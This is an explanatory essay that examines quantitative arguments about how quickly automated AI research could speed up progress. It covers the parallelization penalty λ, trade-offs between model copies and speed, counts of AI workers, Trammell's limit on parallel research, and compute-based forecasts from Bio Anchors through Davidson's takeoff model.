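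Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that labs happen to be at the point where extra labor stops helping. The compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, so research has proceeded at very different ratios of labor to compute. Companies also can't buy much faster or much better employees at any price, so they haven't been able to keep adding speed until it stopped helping. Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people but have similar computers. The aliens could argue that extra speed would hardly help them, but they would be wrong if SlowCorp really is much worse than NormalCorp. The example counts against assuming that the benefits of speed stop at the human level, but it doesn't show that they continue for another factor of 50.

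A commenter on *Slow corporations* argued that progress is limited by the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, rather than by total compute. That number may have changed little since AlexNet, because the largest models grew along with everything else. If so, the ten-million-fold rise is weak evidence about bottlenecks. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, with perhaps a thousandth of the training compute, and run many experiments close to that scale. He estimated that this would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, and the commenter agreed that the strategy was plausible.

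Another reader pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee and no time to learn how to use them. Labs have adapted their methods to the present ratio of people to chips. If they had always had SlowCorp's ratio, they would have automated far more of their routine experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. So some of SlowCorp's slowdown comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp wouldn't get a matching speedup from that part. If that part accounts for a factor of 2 in the guessed 10x slowdown, the inferred speedup is 5x. This seems a good reason to be less confident than Greenblatt and Lifland that 10x is a minimum.

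Readers of the SlowCorp thought experiment are also meant to ignore the difficulty of fitting a long training run into SlowCorp's single week. One commenter couldn't, and found that slow data transfer between chips was the main reason SlowCorp seemed hopeless. That intuition is about hardware, so it isn't evidence about the value of faster thought.

A reader who broadly accepted the argument still preferred 10x to 20x, because a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times. Greenblatt answered that even with a λ of 0.4, 50 times the staff would give about a 5x speedup, on top of the 50x from speed itself. The argument therefore depends mostly on the speed multiple.

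### Newman's objection and Greenblatt's reply

Speed matters even more in AI 2027's timeline model. By its median estimates, people working without AI help or additional compute would need well over a century to develop artificial superintelligence. The model shortens this to a few years by multiplying the pace of research by 5 once there is a superhuman coder, by 25 for a "superhuman AI researcher", and eventually by 2,000.

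The software entrepreneur Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that such multipliers require nearly every part of the work to speed up. Developing a model also involves cleaning data, designing evaluations and many other activities, some of which will be harder to automate. In the discussion that followed, he imagined 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI barely speeds up ten of them, at least 1% of the work continues at about the old pace, so the whole can go at most about 100 times faster.

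Greenblatt replied that the same objection would apply to pure mathematics, which needs hardly any computation. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times normal speed, he would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster, even though mathematicians do many different things. He concluded that a limit on AI research would have to come from something other than the variety of tasks, most likely compute.

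He also disputed the 100x limit. AI 2027's superhuman researchers are 30 times faster than people, as well as 30 times more numerous. Even if they are only as good as humans at the ten stubborn activities, and extra copies don't help, they finish those activities in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit to 3,000x.

This answer works for thought that can't be divided among several workers, such as following a long chain of reasoning, but not for time that the chips need. If the remaining 1% is waiting for experiments to finish, researchers at 30x wait just as long and the limit remains 100x, unless they find a way to run fewer experiments. Greenblatt accepts that compute bottlenecks could be very important.

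Newman responded that speed is useless where an AI isn't good enough. A huge number of fast AIs that choose experiments badly might be worth little, and people would still have to choose the experiments. Greenblatt answered that AI 2027 defines its superhuman researcher as able to do the whole job of the best human researcher, so by definition it has no such weakness.

Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and he withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But an AI that can do everything needed to improve AI is harder to build than one that can do a researcher's core tasks, so he might now expect the milestones later. The disagreement was now about when the multiplier applies rather than how large it is. Newman and Greenblatt had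 to settle whether the multiplier held for the task that the AIs do worst, and anyone who hears that AIs will work 30 times faster can ask the same question.

Newman still found the largest multipliers hard to believe. A 2,000x gain requires that less than 0.05% of the original time, or under four and a half hours per year, stays at the old pace. Greenblatt also suspects that AI 2027's multipliers are too high, though he thinks it somewhat overestimates how long the work would take unaided humans.

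### Trading copies for speed

In his reply to Newman, Greenblatt treats 30 times the copies at 30 times the speed as one way of using 900 times the labor. A lab can choose the mix of copies and speed, but choosing more speed reduces total output.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chips spend much of the time reading the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Once the chips have the weights, they can compute the next token for many copies of the model together, so extra copies take little additional chip time. This works only while the chips' memory can hold the stored context of every copy, according to a comment on *An optimistic 2027 timeline*. To make a single copy faster, the lab has to spread that copy's calculations over more chips, and each chip then does less useful work.

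Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, says that a lab can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times faster. If k is 5, one copy at 25 times the speed replaces 125 copies, and total output falls by a factor of 5. His own example doesn't follow this rule. He starts with 1.8 million copies and says that a fifth as many could run 25 times faster, but on the same hardware the rule allows only 14,400.

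Suppose a lab's hardware can run 900 copies at human speed, and that this is the most efficient speed. By Steinhardt's rule, the lab could instead run five or six copies at 30x, which would do the work of about 164 people. Running 30 copies at 30x would take more than five times as much hardware. If the most efficient speed is instead 10 times human speed, the lab loses much less work by speeding up, and could run about 17 copies at 30x.

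The exchange can still be worthwhile because fewer workers duplicate less of one another's work. Under Steinhardt's rule, it increases research progress when λ is below two thirds.

Customers can already pay for faster token generation. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model with up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also offers up to 2.5x. By Steinhardt's rule, a 2.5x speedup should cost about 1.6 times as much per token. Anthropic charged six times the normal price at launch in February 2026, according to Willison (2026), and twice the normal price by May, according to claudefa.st's *Fast mode*. With a 2.5x speedup, an agent that normally spends half its time waiting for software tests would finish its work only about 1.4 times as fast.

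The speed of a single copy is also limited. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, must take at least about 100 microseconds to use a chip efficiently. At that rate, a model that does 200 of them in sequence for each token can produce at most 50 tokens per second. Better hardware and smaller models raise this limit, and AI 2027 projected average speeds of 230 tokens per second in early 2027 and 430 by the end of that year.

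Steinhardt estimates that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 8.4 tokens per second, so these speeds are about 6, 27 and 51 times human speed. But this comparison counts words rather than useful thought. An AI that writes 51 times faster than a person thinks, but needs ten times as many words to reach the same conclusion, reaches it only about five times faster.

Chips that are running AI researchers can't also run the experiments those researchers are waiting for. That is why AI 2027 keeps the share of the company's compute that runs AI researchers at 6% throughout 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 14% to 35%.

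## Judging arguments stated as numbers of AI workers or hours of labor

A head-count argument compares the number of AI workers a lab could run with the number of people who do the research now. *Counting AGIs* puts the second number at thousands to tens of thousands. It predicts that AI will improve substantially faster once labs can put at least that many human-level AIs to work on machine learning. The comparison assumes that twice as many workers do twice as much research. If the AIs are better or worse at the work than people, it also assumes that a difference in numbers can make up for the difference in ability.

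### From chips to workers

Forecasters count AI workers by dividing the computation available for running models by the computation needed to do one person's work. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI in 2025, when GPT-5 was the company's leading model.

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on usage fell within that range. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter more for software developers' own products brought the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI's final estimate was 19 trillion.

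The next step is to divide by the tokens in a person's working day. Someone who thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make 19 trillion tokens the work of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day's work. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would be the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

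Another method divides the chips' total computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. At 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, the same chips equal about 100,000 people working around the clock, or about 350,000 working eight hours a day. (Epoch AI describes 100,000 as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the actual factor is 70.) The hardware is the same in every case, so the estimates differ almost entirely because they assume different amounts of computation for a person's work. That amount also varies by task. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, so the same data center can do the work of more translators than programmers.

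OpenAI could not have put all 7 million AI workers on AI research, because its customers were using them. The chips in Epoch AI's calculation were about 44% of the company's total. If OpenAI had used 6% of its total computing capacity, the share in AI 2027, to run AI researchers, it could have run just under a million. That is still about 100 times the combined staff of the leading labs, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000.

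### Hours on the clock

Labs can also count hours of AI labor directly. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, regardless of what it gets done, so an agent that fixes a hundred bugs in an hour adds as much to the total as one that spends the hour on a wrong approach. The human workdays also include time spent managing the agents. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

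If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, the organization would have 4.1 times the labor of its human staff alone. OpenAI doesn't claim this, and it expects overall research progress to lag behind such measures. Converting the 3.1 into human-equivalents would require estimating how long people would have needed to get the same results, which raises all the difficulties of measuring current work acceleration.

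### How falling prices inflate the count

A count of AI workers goes out of date quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question.

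Prices can fall without any change in how much computation a task takes, so a 13-fold yearly fall in prices does not show that the same chips can run 13 times as many AI workers each year. Multiplying by 13 would turn Epoch AI's 7 million workers into 91 million after one year and 1.2 billion after two. But chips also get cheaper, and companies can no longer charge a premium for a new ability once competitors catch up. Roodman and Bye suggest this as one reason why prices fall 75-fold a year when a performance level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One reader of their article added that investors cover the AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may be a subsidy.

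*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes it to a combination of economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Only the algorithms matter for a fixed set of chips. Tadepalli uses an estimate that tries to isolate their effect by taking the prices of models that anyone can download and run, then removing the effect of hardware improvements. By this estimate, the computation needed for a given score on GPQA Diamond falls about 3.2-fold a year.

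| Yearly fall used to update the count | Workers after one year | Workers after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Price, 13-fold | 91 million | 1.2 billion |
| Computation, 3.2-fold | 22 million | 72 million |

The number of chips is growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A forecaster can reasonably multiply the growth in computing capacity by the factor of 3.2, but using the factor of 13 would count cheaper hardware twice.

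Even the lower rate only describes adding workers of the same ability, and labs want more capable ones. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a guess at how a lab might use a tenfold gain in effective compute. The lab could run 3 times as many copies, make each 1.25 times faster, and use the rest to make them more capable. Labor would then rise 3.75-fold rather than tenfold.

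Benchmark questions also leave out much of the cost of real work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of finished, verified work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because it includes failed attempts, checking, and the time of the person who has to approve the result. If a person must spend ten minutes approving each result, cheaper tokens don't reduce that time.

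### Whether workers add up

Even if the count is right and every AI is as good as an average researcher, the gain still depends on λ, the parallelization penalty. With n times as many researchers, research goes n^λ times as fast, if nothing else holds it back.

| λ | 2 times the researchers | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15x | 1.6x | 2.5x | 4x |
| 0.4 | 1.3x | 2.5x | 6.3x | 16x |
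| 0.55 | 1.5x | 3.5x | 13x | 45x |
| 1 | 2x | 10x | 100x | 1,000x |

If a lab adds as many AI workers as it has human researchers, its research workforce doubles, but with λ at 0.4 research goes only about a third faster. The threshold in *Counting AGIs* therefore seems too low for a substantial acceleration, unless the AIs are also faster or better than people. With 100 times as many researchers, the estimated speedup is twice as large with λ at 0.55 as with λ at 0.4.

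There is little evidence to settle that choice. Greenblatt has used 0.4, which was about the harshest penalty he had heard of and which he believes comes from studies of software. Other forecasters have discussed values as low as 0.2, at which a thousand researchers would achieve no more than one researcher working at four times normal speed.

Greenblatt finds even 0.4 hard to believe over such a wide range. It implies that 1,000 average researchers at OpenAI are as productive as one average researcher working at 16 times normal speed. He can just about imagine the company's best researcher, working at that speed, competing with the whole company, but λ compares people of equal ability. The same 0.4 also implies that 1,000 researchers are as productive as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which seems reasonable to him. A second researcher can usually find useful work that the first isn't doing,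 but this is harder for the thousandth. Greenblatt's median for the range that matters in takeoff is about 0.55, and he considers 0.4 plausible there.

This is why *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* lowers λ from 0.7 for its 5-fold increase in staff to 0.3 for its 50-fold increase. Over both increases, research speeds up about tenfold, as it would with a constant λ of 0.42. But a forecaster who measured 0.7 in small labs and applied it to the 50-fold increase would expect research to go 15 times faster instead of about 3 times.

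Forecasters also disagree about what λ includes. Greenblatt uses it only for the disadvantage of extra workers compared with extra speed. In other models, λ is lower because it also reflects the shortage of compute when more researchers want to run experiments. Someone who takes a low λ from such a model and then adjusts separately for scarce compute counts the shortage twice.

Adding up workers can also make AI labor look less useful than it is. Redwood Research supposes that a lab whose research is fully automated could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, and multiplies these to get a million research scientists. If the lab previously had 2,000 people of similar ability, a million is 500 times as many, which gives a gain of 12x with λ at 0.4. But the lab has only ten times as many researchers, each working 50 times faster. The extra researchers give a gain of 2.5x, and the speed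 multiplies that by 50, for a total of about 125x before accounting for time spent waiting for experiments. Greenblatt avoids the mistake by adding that the million can merge in groups of 50 into single, faster thinkers, but anyone who repeats only the million understates the gain by a factor of ten.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

With a constant λ, each extra researcher adds less than the last but always adds something. If λ is 0.4, every tenfold increase in researchers makes research 2.5 times faster, whether the lab starts with ten researchers or ten billion. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible.

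His example is a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. The standard model has no such limit. If 100 engineers would need a year, then with λ at 0.4 the model implies that about 600 billion times as many could finish in ten minutes.

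Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever allows people or AIs to divide up research, work on it at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the production line would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, would also count. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that this technology can put to use.

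Suppose a lab's tools can support at most 100,000 researchers. With λ at 0.4, going from 10,000 researchers to 100,000 makes research 2.5 times faster. Going on to 7 million adds no further speed, although the standard formula would give almost 14 times the speed at 10,000. The lab can raise the limit by developing better tools, but that also takes research, which extra workers can speed up only to a limited extent.

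Whether automated research leads to an explosion then depends on how quickly the limit rises.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The standard model's prediction holds |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technology being researched | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
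| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research would run into such a limit. One is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that many of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. With more chips, a lab can run more experiments at once, but each takes as long as before until someone builds faster chips or finds a way to shorten it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also considers it very unlikely that a round of self-improvement can shrink to almost no time. If each round improves AI by the same factor, the growth rate rises while the rounds get shorter and then levels off, possibly at a very high rate.

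A lab also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's technology, a device storing them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

The other reason is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions. AIs may be much better at this than people, because new copies can start with what existing ones know, without years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects that replacing people with AIs could raise the limit a great deal in one jump, but a fast-growing population of AIs could still reach the new limit.

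The similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate also makes them likely to have the same ideas. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually build AI teams more diverse than human ones. For now, a λ estimated from human researchers could be too low for AIs, because AIs share information easily, or too high, because they think alike.

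We can't infer the limit from past growth. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in using them all, so the data come mostly from times when the limit didn't matter. His argument is a good reason not to trust a formula far outside the range where anyone has tested it. But it doesn't include an estimate of the limit, so we can't use it to judge whether a million AI researchers would be too many.

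He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. All groups would get the same amount of time. Researchers who keep working on a problem slow down as they use up the easy ideas, and comparing groups over a fixed period helps to separate that slowdown from the inefficiency of working in parallel. The experimenters could see when additional agents begin to duplicate work or interfere with one another, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point.

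They could also look at past improvements to NanoGPT. Researchers could have found independent improvements at the same time, while improvements that depend on earlier ones probably had to come in order. Results from NanoGPT might be too optimistic for a leading lab, because a small model trains quickly and agents working on it spend much less time waiting for results than researchers whose experiments take weeks.

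### Exchanging ability for numbers

The calculations so far assume that the AIs are as capable as the people they join. When they aren't, forecasters often convert the difference into a number of workers. Tadepalli's objection that no number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford applies to direct conversions of this kind. Davidson uses a more careful method that avoids comparing the students with Radford directly.

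Davidson suggests that a researcher one standard deviation more productive than average might speed up progress as much as tripling the number of researchers, which makes progress 1.5 times faster. He then assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the speed of progress by 1.5 again. At 5.7 standard deviations, progress is ten times faster, which in the model is equivalent to having about 510 times as many average researchers.

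Davidson accepts that there may be no number of average researchers who could achieve what such a genius could. He also accepts that his model is extremely unrealistic about literal copies, because it assumes that adding more of them always helps. But he hopes the two errors roughly cancel if most of the "copies" stand for greater ability and greater ability keeps helping.

This works only when the number is used within the model that produced it. The 510 comes from a λ of about 0.37, since 3^0.37 is 1.5. Someone who treats it as an ordinary head count and applies a λ of 0.55 will expect progress to be 31 times faster instead of ten. Trammell's limit would also apply to 510 people who have to divide up their work, but not to one person with better ideas.

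The size of each step is also uncertain. Davidson's parameters implied that training a model with ten times the effective compute would make research four times faster. He got 2.2 times when he estimated this speedup from a survey of lab researchers by AI 2027's forecasters and a guess by Greenblatt. With λ at 0.4, a fourfold speedup is equivalent to having 32 times as many workers, and a 2.2-fold speedup to having only 7 times as many. Davidson thought he might have given too much weight to ability, but the lower figure also looked wrong to him because it implied that doubling training compute would help less than running twice as many copies.

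Tadepalli avoids part of the problem by dividing research into tasks and asking which ones an AI can do at all. If an AI can't do a task, extra copies don't help with it. But for tasks the AI can do, Tadepalli still treats doing excellent work as equivalent to doing adequate work at a lower cost, and admits that the original objection applies there too. Exchanging quality for quantity is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. Ten adequate attempts at fixing a bug may be as good as one excellent attempt, because a test can show which ones worked, but it is less clear that ten adequate opinions about what to research next can replace one excellent opinion.

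A head count can also understate what very capable AIs would do. Greenblatt thinks the best Go program we could now make with 10^25 FLOP would easily beat the best human player from a billion Earths, so no realistic number of people is equivalent to it. Redwood Research's projection for a lab that gains a millionfold in effective compute after automating its research comes to 4 billion workers. That figure reflects only the AIs' number and speed, but the projection also has them about six standard deviations better than the best humans.

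One critic of Davidson's approach argued that an AI smarter than any person might find many ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for everyone before it. The rate at which human researchers have used up easy ideas would then be a poor guide to the AI's progress. Davidson replied that researchers could look for this effect among people by checking whether the gains from ability get larger toward the top, and he guessed that they do. The survey he had used compared the median researcher with the best ones, and he suspected that going from the tenth-best researcher to the very best might bring a speedup similar to the one in that comparison.

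## Judging arguments stated in computing operations (FLOP)

Every count of AI workers depends on how much computation it takes to do one person's work, and the oldest way to estimate that is to estimate how much computation the brain does. If a brain has 10^14 connections between neurons, each connection passes on one signal per second, and a computer needs ten operations to imitate each signal, then matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second. Each of the three numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten, so the product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

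Forecasters have long compared such figures with the speed of computers. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted it for the late 2020s. But a computer as fast as a brain still needs the right software, which in machine learning comes from training a model. The computation needed for training requires a separate estimate.

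In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", usually called Bio Anchors, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI. That total is the computation the model uses on each example multiplied by the number of examples. The brain gives a rough idea of the model's size, but not of how long the model must run on each example, and going from ten seconds to a month multiplies the total by about 260,000. Cotra therefore spread her estimate over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). One of her highest guesses was all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history.

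Cotra also estimated how quickly better algorithms lower the training requirement and how quickly the largest training runs grow, as Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on the main takeaways from his 2023 report. Human-level AI becomes possible when the largest runs reach the falling requirement.

### How Cotra's forecast fared

Cotra's median date was around 2050, which most forecasters now consider too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumptions with later data. She was close on spending and the price of computation. Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow about 30% a year. It actually grew about 200% a year, roughly tripling each year.

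Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet work directly on reducing the computation needed to train human-level AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast. Astral Codex Ten adds that image recognition was by then an easy task with few large gains left, while algorithms for the most advanced AI were improving faster.

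A difference in growth rates has a large effect over many orders of magnitude. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If human-level AI takes 10^36, training compute has to grow by 13 orders of magnitude. That would take about 23 years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Astral Codex Ten attributes to the older forecasts, but less than 13 years at the 10.7-fold yearly growth that actually occurred.

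### Davidson's framework, step by step

Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy builds on Cotra's forecast by including the effect of AI systems that speed up research before they can do all of it. Its numbers are out of date, but many forecasters still use its method.

The first step is to combine hardware and algorithms into effective compute. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth as much computation as 2020 algorithms to reach the same ability, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten 2020 FLOP. The effective compute of the largest training run is then

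algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add up when we measure them in orders of magnitude per year.

The second step is to estimate the gap between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can readily do all of them, measured by how many times more effective compute it takes to train the second. Davidson had only weak evidence, which gave conflicting estimates. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two jumps of that size, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Brain sizes suggested about 2 orders of magnitude. People with 10% larger brains have about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would have about 120 extra, if the relationship held that far. A model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training compute,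 which is 2 orders of magnitude.

The brain comparison treats intelligence as a single scale. But computers are much better suited to some tasks than to others, so AI might learn a fifth of all tasks long before the rest. That would widen the gap between the FLOP needed for a fifth of tasks and the FLOP needed for all of them. Davidson's best guess for this gap was 4 orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, but he considered anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible.

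The third step converts this gap into a time. With human investment alone, Davidson expected effective compute to grow fivefold a year at first, then slow to 2.5-fold because a single training run can use only a limited share of the world's AI chips. That averages about half an order of magnitude per year, so crossing the gap would take 8 years.

A fuller simulation adds further bottlenecks, so it gives 12 years without AI's help and 5 with it. If AI can do half of all research tasks, research in the model goes 2 to 8 times faster, depending on how many AIs do the work.

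Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs, which gave his median of about three years. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs took less than 10 months and another tenth took more than 12 years. He had rejected inputs that implied AI could already do much more than it could in 2023, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude, or about 2,000-fold. The 10,000-fold gap and the three-year median therefore come from different calculations.

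### What changed in the later updates

In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data.

| | Davidson, 2023 | Crox, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of effective compute | about 2.5x | about 12x |
| Effective compute needed to train AI that can do all tasks | 10^36 FLOP | 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and all tasks | 10,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
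| When AI can do all tasks | about 2040 | about 2030 |

(Davidson's simulations had a median of 2043, but Crox starts from 2040. Crox also puts the growth in the old forecast at 2.5x, where Astral Codex Ten has 3.6x.)

The new growth rate came from Epoch AI's data on chips and algorithms, but the training requirement was more of a guess. Crox estimated that leading models in late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then used Davidson's figures to calculate that automating everything would take about 200,000 times as much compute. He admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

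The new growth rate alone moves the date from 2040 to late 2034, and the new requirement alone moves it to 2032. Together they move it to late 2028. Crox's figure of 2030 is an average over several scenarios. In the most aggressive one, AI could do every task by the end of 2026, which now looks too fast.

Crox's result depends on a training requirement 5,000 times lower as well as on corrected growth rates, although Astral Codex Ten presents it as evidence that correcting the growth rates is enough to repair the old forecasts. The role of the lower requirement gives some support to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog. The reply argues that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can check the new requirement directly until someone trains the kind of system it describes.

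Comparisons between forecasts also need a common base year. Davidson's report measures effective FLOP relative to 2020 algorithms, while Crox uses 2022 algorithms. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the same training run has nine times as many effective FLOP in Davidson's unit as in Crox's.

### The exchange rate between algorithms and compute

Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency mostly run from 1.5x to 10x. The table applies this range to a 10,000-fold gap as an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that compute grows 3.3x a year, which is Cunningham and colleagues' figure for the total supply of AI chips, and that AI does not speed up progress.

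| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5x | 5.8 |
| 3x | 10x | 4.0 |
| 10x | 33x | 2.6 |

If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, the time in years is log(10,000) / (log 3.3 + log g). The choice of g can cut this time by more than half, but the size of the gap matters even more. With g at 3, Davidson's plausible range of 1 to 8 orders of magnitude for the gap gives takeoffs of 1 to 8 years.

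The largest training run also doesn't have to grow as fast as the total supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4x to 5x a year in training compute since 2010, with little data after 2024. At 4.5x a year, the middle row of the table becomes 3.5 years.

A forecaster who raises g may also have to widen the gap. If algorithms have been improving 10x a year rather than 3x, past gains in ability took more effective compute than people thought, and future gains probably will too. A gap inferred from several years of past progress should therefore grow from 4 orders of magnitude to about 6, and the takeoff still lasts four years. This correction isn't needed if the gap was estimated by training larger models with the same algorithms.

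The table also treats algorithms and compute as independent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress. If compute growth slows from 3.3x to 1.5x a year while algorithms keep improving 3x a year, crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes about 6 years. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, crossing it takes nearly 12.

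### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The lowest and highest estimates measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds model size and training data fixed and finds a gain of around 1.6x a year. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) also counts better data and post-training, the later stages of training in which models learn skills such as step-by-step reasoning. Ho's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. Labs spend billions of dollars on data, so some of this broader gain comes from spending rather than new algorithmic ideas.

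Estimates can be higher still if they measure how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures the training compute needed to match an ability that earlier models already had. On this basis, efficiency rose 16x to 60x a year from 2023 to 2025.

Developers can catch up with little compute through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the larger model's training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Rates that include distillation are therefore too high for forecasting the most capable models, which have no better model to learn from.

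Similar numbers can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3x to 4x a year. One is Epoch AI's, for training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the prices of running models. A lab can reduce the compute needed for training without making the finished model cheaper to run, so the similarity is only weak evidence for any of the three.

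There is also very little data. One common method picks a level of ability and tracks the smallest amount of training compute that reaches it. This can give absurd results. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would be a 244 million-fold gain (5^12) in a year. More complex statistical methods avoid such results but need other assumptions. One of Ho's earlier estimates assumed that all labs had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that this assumption could make the estimate as much as nine times too high.

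Even if measured perfectly, a gain in training efficiency would depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. From small experiments and a survey of other research, they could account for less than 100-fold. They also compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the gain is more than 20,000-fold. The largest experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP, so that figure extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude.

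If the trend holds, the growing benefit of a few old discoveries accounts for much of what looks like a steady stream of new ones. For example, labs gained more from the transformer each time they trained a larger model. Adding AI researchers would not produce such gains unless the training runs grew too.

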